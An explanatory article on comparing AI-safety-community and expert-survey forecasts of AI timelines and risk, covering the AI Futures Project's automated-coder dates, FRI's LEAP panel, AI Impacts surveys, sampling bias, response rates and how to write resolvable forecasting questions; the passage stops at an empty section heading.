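# Comparing AI-safety-community and expert forecasts of AI timelines, adoption and risk

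## The disagreement and the proposal to compare forecasts

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon it will match human workers, how quickly firms and governments will adopt it, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Those who work on severe risks from AI often expect fast and dangerous progress. Most of the computer scientists, economists and policy researchers whom governments consult expect slower change. In April 2026 Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), proposed collecting specific forecasts from both sides, comparing them with what happens, and using the results to decide how far to trust each side.

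### The groups

The AI safety community consists of researchers, forecasters and advocates who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It has no agreed membership. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) brought the community's faster forecasts to a wide audience in *AI 2027*. They predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and wrote a detailed scenario of how this might happen. Several of them belong to the AI Futures Project, a small research group that has since published revised dates several times.

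Typical experts are computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers recruited for surveys because of their professional standing, regardless of their views on AI risk. Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. FRI repeatedly surveys both groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and also includes members of the US public.

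The heads of AI companies need separate treatment because they see unpublished results and have products to sell. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, within five years. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the World Economic Forum early in 2025 to expect AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

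Much of the disagreement is over whether AI will change society on a historic scale within years (the transformative-AI view) or have large effects that slow adoption and other bottlenecks will spread over decades (the gradual view). A person's group does not determine which view they hold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, a typical concern of the safety community. The university researchers were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

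### Medians, percentiles and accountable forecasts

A probability forecast gives an event a chance between 0 and 100%. To forecast when an event will happen, the forecaster spreads the probability over future years and summarizes the result as dates. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event will have occurred. The chance reaches 50% by the 50th percentile, or median, and 90% by the 90th percentile.

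Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give a worked example in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August 2026, they each forecast when an automated coder would arrive. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
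| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for an automated coder are about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are about forty years apart, so comparing only the medians would miss most of the difference. Kokotajlo is 90% confident of an automated coder by April 2030, whereas Lifland puts the chance only slightly above 50%.

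The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their mode when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode because the event cannot come before the date of the forecast but could come very long after it, which gives the forecast a long tail of late years.

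Surveys add a second kind of median, the middle answer among many people, which can hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 LEAP survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter a 30% chance, that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems.

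A forecast is accountable if other people can check it later. The forecaster has to commit in advance to an event, a deadline and a probability, and somebody has to write resolution criteria that define what outcome counts as yes. Musk's deadline has passed, but his claim, as Gizmodo reports it, is hard to score because it contains no test for being more intelligent than any human. Even with good criteria, a single forecast says little about how accurate a forecaster is. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that person may have been wrong or merely unlucky, and only a long run of forecasts can separate the two.

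Accountability also depends on accurate reporting. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* originally stated that panelists gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow AI progress. A reader objected that the figure was the chance that this scenario would match reality better than the moderate and rapid scenarios, even if none of the three matched it closely. FRI agreed to correct the wording.

### The dates that each group gave in 2026

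The safety community's best-documented dates come from the AI Futures Project, and they have moved in both directions. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

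The August forecasts relied less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues preferred to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version of their model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *u* is uplift today, *U* the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and *D* the doubling time, then:

waiting time = *D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

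Kokotajlo's own estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5 months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks.

The inputs are judgements based on thin evidence. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated the uplift at 4. Replacing Kokotajlo's 2 with METR's 1.2 moves the date in the simple model to about May 2029. Keeping his 2 but assuming a doubling time of ten months moves it to early 2030. Both dates are still far earlier than any in the expert surveys, so a sceptic would have to dispute the exponential trend itself or deny that an automated coder would quickly lead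 to anything broader.

In November 2026 the group changed its dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar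 work will arrive before 2028. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Much of the change also depends on a single METR report, whose range is wide.

Others in or near the safety community are more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for slow adoption by adding a separate delay before AI actually does even half of those jobs, with a 50% chance that the delay is shorter than ten years.

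LEAP's panelists gave much later dates in the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would likely happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

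These figures assume that AGI comes before 2100, a condition readers can easily overlook. The experts put an 80% chance on that, and a 50% chance on AGI coming by 2050 if it does, which makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it puts the experts' unconditional date well after the headline date of 2050.

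The third source is the long-running survey by the research group AI Impacts, whose fourth round appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 people. They gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The answers date from December 2024, so they predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

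The same survey asked when machines could automate every occupation, and the answer was 2098. The two milestones sound alike, but their dates are 56 years apart. In the previous round, of October 2023, Korzekwa and co-authors found an even larger gap, between 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suspects that the definitions and the form of the questions contribute.

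### Why these dates do not measure the gap

The following table sets the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecasters and date of answer | Event | Condition | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Median November 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Median January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
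| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
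| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | None reported | Even odds by 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | None reported | Even odds by 2098 | Portfolio |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the groups disagree. An automated coder has to replace software engineers. AGI in LEAP's sense has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, be sold commercially, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A person could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in LEAP's sense in 2050.

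The forecasts also assume different conditions. In August the AI Futures Project resolved an ambiguity in its earlier work by making all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. LEAP's panelists can allow for regulation, war or a collapse in investment. Part of the gap may therefore reflect different expectations about politics rather than technology.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work is a closer match for LEAP's question. The safety forecasters give this a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' figures imply only about 20% by 2039 (80% times 25%). The AI Futures milestone demands more capability, since it requires AI better than top human experts, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. LEAP's price limit, commercial sale requirement and need for a panel majority make it look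 larger. A real disagreement almost certainly remains, but these figures can't establish its size in years. Changing the question can shift a single group's answers by 56 years, so only identical questions will show what the groups disagree about.

### Rosenberg's proposal

Rosenberg begins with the influence that such forecasts already have. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours bases some of its advice on AI timelines. Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 informs much of Anthropic's work and its approaches to policymakers. Foundations and governments are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, and Rosenberg expects governments to spend billions more on AI's economic effects.

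These decisions rest on conflicting forecasts. Economists, for example, strongly influence policy on AI and the economy. Some researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, think economists are badly mistaken about the near term, while other commentators expect them to be about right. Rosenberg wants researchers to record what each group believes now, so that policymakers can later see which group was right and rely on it more. He thinks the comparison will matter most if AI progresses very fast, because governments would then have to make major decisions quickly.

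Rosenberg has an interest in this conclusion. He co-founded FRI with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, most of FRI's funding goes to AI-related forecasting research, and he made the proposal while replying to a critic who doubted that forecasting deserves its funding. He described much of what he wrote as his personal perspective. The case for comparing the groups does not depend on trusting him, but his claims that FRI's work has influenced AI companies and US security officials are harder to assess because he says most of the details are confidential.

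If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, questions about 2040 or 2050 will resolve long after the important decisions have been made. A useful comparison therefore needs questions that resolve within months or a few years and on which the two sides clearly disagree.

The comparison also needs enough forecasters on both sides. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in AI industry, AI policy and other fields predict the kind of transformative effects that company heads and the safety community discuss. He acknowledges that FRI's samples include some such forecasters, but too few for a true "horse-race" between the two views.

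The LEAP wave of that spring fits his description. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to place AI's effect by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by social impact. It reports that experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity, and another 35% in total to the two levels above it, which cover changes on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. Among experts who had also answered in mid-2025, the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Many typical experts thus take a transformative outcome seriously as a possibility, but expecting one is a stronger position, and average probabilities don't show how many people hold it.

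Rosenberg proposes collecting more forecasts explicitly from people who hold the transformative-AI view, so that later studies can compare the two views. FRI does not appear to have published such a comparison since. Its report on the spring wave gives results for experts, superforecasters and the public, but no separate figures for forecasters who hold the transformative-AI view.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a smaller test of the same kind, a survey in which people with early and late timelines answered the same questions about AI in 2025. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. The survey sorted people by their timelines, so it did not compare the safety community with typical experts, and it covered only one year. Epoch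 AI adds that better benchmark scores may or may not lead to wider effects on society, so two forecasters can agree about next year's scores while their dates for AGI are decades apart.

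## Deciding who represents each group

Researchers who compare two groups must decide who counts as a member of each, find those people and persuade enough of them to reply. Their choice of whom to include can widen or narrow the gap they find between the groups.

### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely superintelligence, a machine far better than every human in most professions, was to follow within 30 years, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

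| Group | When asked | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after | Average chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
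| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Of the four groups, the Oxford attendees were the closest to today's AI safety community, although most of them did technical work and wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence. The most cited authors were the closest to typical experts. The median dates of these two groups were only ten years apart, but the groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The Oxford attendees gave three times as high a chance of an existential catastrophe, and also a higher chance of an extremely good outcome (28% against 20%).

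The overall median of 2040 is misleading. It matches the Oxford attendees' median, while the other three groups' medians fall between 2048 and 2050. The Oxford attendees supplied 42% of the replies because 65% of them answered, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended, and they thought those groups responded at higher rates because the attendees knew them.

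They also worried that people who thought the whole idea was confused would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To test for this bias, they picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to respond. Three replied. The two from the most-cited list gave earlier dates than their group's median, the opposite of what this bias would lead one to expect, but three answers are very weak evidence. Anyone who shared Dreyfus's view was also unlikely to respond to another email. The published medians also leave out sceptics who did reply, the 7 who answered "never" for the 50% date and the 28 who did so for the 90% date.

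Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found a similar pattern in a later survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They questioned people at ICML, IJCAI and HLAI, three AI conferences held in 2018. HLAI is devoted to human-level AI. The conference a person attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. HLAI attendees expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it.

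### Asking every author

AI Impacts invites every recent author at leading AI venues to take its survey, which gives it a large, clearly defined population that other researchers can sample again. But that population contains only technical researchers, who may know little about forecasting or how firms adopt new technology. The respondents are also self-selected, and about 10% of those invited replied in the latest round.

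A response rate that low leaves a lot of room for error. If 10% of the people invited replied and half of them hold some view, those respondents make up only 5% of everyone invited. The views of the other 90% are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. At the Oxford attendees' response rate of 65%, the range would be about 33% to 68%.

The ends of these ranges are unlikely because they would require all the non-respondents to agree with each other. But there is some evidence of non-response bias. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that respondents to the first AI Impacts survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than the researchers who did not respond. Both traits were associated with earlier dates for human-level AI, so the published dates were probably somewhat earlier than the whole population would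 have given.

### How FRI recruited LEAP's panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted LEAP to represent the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and they drew up lists for four professions:

- **Computer scientists:** the 200 most cited authors in AI, another 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences.
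- **Economists:** highly cited authors on growth, technology and AI, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
- **Industry staff:** core contributors to models from the leading AI labs, and randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- **Policy researchers:** up to five randomly chosen research staff from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

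They also added people from *TIME* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. When these lists yielded too few participants, they added more people, such as speakers at conferences on the economics of AI.

| Profession | First list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
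| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

LEAP has 339 experts, and the remaining 59 probably joined through recommendations. FRI asked experts to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, and sent 172 more invitations as a result. It then reclassified all the experts by current employer, which gave 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

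The other two groups were easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part. It also invited about 2,600 members of the public, mostly people who had worked hard in its earlier studies, and about 1,400 took part. FRI weighted the public's answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income, education and political party. This weighting can't correct for the participants' unusual diligence.

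The experts who accepted differed from the full group invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to wherever they will do the most good, made up 14% of the people invited and 28% of the respondents.

Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks and anyone whose employer had ever had funding ties to the movement. Their definition so covers most of the AI safety community as well as some people who reject its views. If the 28% holds for the whole panel, about 95 of LEAP's supposedly typical experts have such ties. The policy category in particular mixes the two sides, since it includes staff of both the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, and AI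 Now, which focuses on the power of technology companies and the harm their products already do.

To correct for the uneven response, FRI used a method from opinion polling called raking. The target share for people with effective altruist ties was 15%, so if this were the only characteristic adjusted for, each of them would count as about 0.54 of a person (15/28) and everyone else as about 1.18 (85/72). Raking adjusts for one characteristic after another, including age, experience, education and lab employment, and repeats the cycle until all the shares are close to their targets.

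The weights barely affected the results. In each of the first three waves, the median shift across all the expert forecasts was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. The weights cut the share of experts with effective altruist ties from 28% to 15%. If all of those experts had forecast more progress than the panel's median, the cut would have moved that median from the 69th to the 59th percentile of the other experts' forecasts. A shift that large would have been visible, so experts with these ties probably did not differ so sharply from the others on most questions. But the weights also more than doubled the influence of staff from the top labs, which may have pushed the median the other way, and the published test combines the two effects.

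Weights also cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as Dreyfus's conviction that the whole exercise was misguided. A survey's funder might influence who joins. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 for the panel under the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI. Experts who think those risks are exaggerated may be less willing to take part, though FRI's figures can't show whether they are.

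Some panelists then dropped out. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. These were 82%, 97% and 73% of the people in each group who completed at least one of the first three waves. Among the experts, industry staff had the lowest response rate, with 57 of 76 answering, compared with 60 of 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues report that expert responses fell by 23% between the first and second waves, more than these counts imply, and by only 4% between the second and third.

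Some panelists also skip questions they have inside information about, so forecasts of upcoming models may not include the people who know those models best.

Drop-out matters because FRI wants to track changes of opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a repeated panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But if sceptics leave, the median will move even if nobody changes their mind, so researchers need to compare the same people over time.

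### The XPT's experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as superforecasters and experts in various fields relevant to existential risk, so not all of the experts specialised in AI. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other FRI material reverses the numbers, but a difference of nine people would hardly alter the comparison.

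The experts' social ties could matter more. Readers of the tournament's report pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is a weak sign of belief, since people may go once out of curiosity. The 42% also covers experts on every risk in the tournament, not only AI. It isn't comparable with LEAP's 28%, which is based mainly on people's work, funding and declared support.

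Even so, the XPT's experts don't represent typical experts well. They gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than the superforecasters did, and the headline comparison can't show how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from ties to a community where such views are common. Comparing the experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't would help, but with roughly 35 people in one group and 50 in the other, only a large difference would be detectable.

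### Relevant expertise and divided membership

No profession has all the knowledge that these forecasts require. AI researchers understand the technology, economists know more about how firms adopt it, and staff at AI companies see results before publication. Safety researchers have spent more time than almost anyone else studying scenarios of very rapid change. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on near-term events. The best choice of experts may therefore depend on whether a question is about, for example, next year's models or employment in 2040.

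In LEAP, profession has made little difference to forecasts so far. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The subgroups are small, so the comparisons could miss moderate differences. Still, recruiting more economists or more computer scientists seems unlikely to reproduce the disagreement between the safety community and typical experts.

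Some people belong to more than one group. A safety researcher at a leading AI company also belongs to the AI industry, and most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed shared one of the safety community's main worries. When someone was on two of their lists, Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire and counted the reply in both groups. Counting people twice makes the groups look more alike. If the same people make up 20% of each group, a ten-year gap between the average dates given by everyone else will shrink to eight. Leaving these people out makes the groups look further apart, because it removes those most familiar with both sides.

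Beliefs also influence which group people join. People who think AI may soon cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to work on AI safety, so the safety community would give higher estimates of risk than other experts even if its members had learned nothing from their work. Typical experts are selected in this way too. An economist who becomes convinced that transformative AI is close may leave to work on it, which would leave the remaining economists more sceptical on average. Researchers could ask people what they believed before they entered their field, although memories of old beliefs are unreliable. Following a panel for years and recording who changes jobs would give better evidence.

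Another option is to select people for their views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. This is a good way to find out why people disagree, but it can't measure how far apart two communities are, because the organisers chose the participants for their disagreement.

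### Disagreement inside a group

Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. To work this out, they asked experts for a range as well as a central figure, fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers, and merged the distributions into one. The variance of the merged distribution, which is its average squared distance from the mean, divides exactly into two parts:

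total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

In one LEAP question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Their merged distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance, and disagreement between them made up the other 47%. If they had all agreed on the central figure but remained just as unsure, the standard deviation would have fallen only to about 16 points.

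The 51% refers to disagreement between individuals, and most of it could be within each community. If two equally large groups have averages 10 points apart, that gap adds only (10/2)², or 25, to the variance, which is about 5% of the total in the work-hours example. A 10-point difference in how much work AI assists could still matter a great deal to a government. The 51% also depends on the shape of the distributions the researchers fitted, and it covers only questions on which experts could give a range.

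A median may not show any of this disagreement. Suppose 80 people give an event a 10% chance and 20 people give it 90%. The median is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the 20 had said 50%. The average, 26%, reflects the minority's answers, but it would be the same if all 100 people had said 26%, so readers also need the spread. LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 23% that the world of 2030 would match a rapid-progress scenario better than a slow or moderate one. The upper quartile was 30%, so three-quarters of them gave it 30% or less.

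Comparing Kokotajlo's personal forecast with LEAP's median is unfair because people who become known for their forecasts may well hold more extreme views than the typical member of their own community. Nobody has published a comparable median for safety researchers as a whole.

### A sample that both sides could accept

A fair comparison would use two lists compiled by the same rules. The organisers could represent the safety community with the most cited authors on AI safety and a random selection of staff from organisations that work mainly on severe AI risks. They could draw typical experts from LEAP's first lists, with the same balance of prominent and randomly chosen people, so that one side's best-known members aren't compared with the other side's average ones. Each side would propose names for its own list and could object to names on the other. The organisers would publish the rules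 before anyone saw a question.

People who qualified for both lists would form a separate category, and the organisers would report the gap both with and without them. All participants would also answer one fixed question when they enrolled, about whether they held the transformative-AI view or the gradual view. Analysts could then check whether safety researchers who expect slow progress make forecasts closer to those of other safety researchers or to those of other people who expect slow progress.

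About 100 people in each group would be enough for many questions. If central forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points across people, as they did for work hours, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is 15 × √(2/100), or about 2 points. A true difference of 6 points would usually be detectable. With 25 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 12 points to be detected as reliably.

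The organisers should invite a few hundred people and follow up persistently, rather than write to thousands. The invitations should come jointly from people trusted by each side, because knowing the organisers seems to have raised response rates a lot in 2012. The organisers would ask anyone who declined one short question, such as when they expect a particular milestone, to test whether people who decline think differently from those who take part. Staff at the top AI labs would need the most attention, since LEAP found them the hardest to recruit.

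A third group, made up of superforecasters, would answer the same questions. The organisers would use the same method to combine each group's answers, publish the spread alongside the median, and list the forecasts of well-known individuals separately.

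## Writing questions that both groups accept as a test

Both groups have to accept a question before anyone knows the answer, because afterwards each side will prefer the reading that favours it.

### From "AGI by 2030" to a checkable question

The claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 is too vague to score, because believers and critics could still disagree in 2030 about whether an impressive AI system that makes mistakes counts as AGI.

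LEAP's definition of AGI is a good starting point for a more exact one. Under it, AI outperforms the professionals in an occupation only if it does better on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. FRI fixed the human standard at the 2025 level because professionals who improve by using AI would otherwise keep raising it. The conditions on sale and cost exclude a system that a company keeps to itself or that is extremely expensive to run. The deadline also needs to be exact, since "by 2030" could mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030.

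Somebody also has to check the outcome. LEAP leaves this to a vote of its panelists. Organisers who wanted a direct test could draw some occupations at random, collect work from professionals in each, and ask judges to compare it with the AI's work without knowing which is which. Their question might read:

> By the end of 2030, will an AI system on public sale outperform at least nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the test tasks in each of 20 occupations, at no more than five times the cost of their labour? The organisers will draw the occupations and collect the professionals' work before the survey opens. They will test the leading systems every December and cancel the question if they cannot run the final test.

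This version is easier to check than LEAP's, but it is a weaker test. If AI still fell short in 5% of occupations, a random sample of 20 would include none of those occupations 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Both sides might still object. Safety researchers may worry most about AI that a company uses internally and never sells, so the organisers could ask the question with and without the condition on public sale. People who hold the gradual view may object that a set of tidy test tasks is not a job, so the organisers could add separate questions about adoption.

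Some question writers choose an event that is easier to observe. Metaculus resolved *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* to "no". Claims are easy to verify, but they depend on a company's publicity as well as its technology.

### Competing definitions of AGI

Metaculus also has two long-running questions about AGI, each based on a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), pass a test of common-sense language understanding and a school mathematics exam, and learn a difficult Atari game. For the stronger "general AI", the system must pass a longer and tougher Turing test, assemble a model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

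AI Impacts calls its milestone for tasks "high-level machine intelligence" and its milestone for occupations "full automation of labour". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report telling respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | AI on sale beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | A majority vote of LEAP's panelists |
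| Metaculus's weakly general AI | One system passes four tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | Test results |
| Metaculus's general AI | One system passes harder tests, including a physical assembly task | Test results |
| AI Futures Project's automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | The company's preference, which outsiders can't observe directly |
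| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Experts' judgement of what is feasible |
| AI Impacts' full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Experts' judgement of what is feasible |

These definitions require different abilities and also differ in difficulty. Someone who expects fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics could give an early date for LEAP's AGI and a late one for Metaculus's general AI, because only Metaculus's definition requires the system to handle physical objects.

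A paraphrase can change the standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the spring 2026 wave gives the 90th-percentile criterion in the text, but a footnote describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

The required share of tasks also matters. In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of current human tasks within 25 years, but their median answer for 99% of tasks was 50 years. The standard of human performance varies too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, required machines to beat the median person paid to do a task, a much lower bar than LEAP's.

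AGI already exists under a loose enough definition. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI existed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. LEAP's median expert gave 2050. The two samples differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but these two results don't show that Cybernews polled a more optimistic group.

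A poor choice of milestone can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both expect an automated coder in 2029, but one expects AGI by LEAP's definition in 2031 and the other in 2055. A survey that asked only about automated coders would show them agreeing. The organisers need to ask about several milestones in sequence to find where the forecasts diverge.

In a small pilot, METR (2025) and FRI asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters the same questions about how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. People can answer such questions without agreeing on when the conditions will be met.

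### Tasks, occupations and the form of the answer

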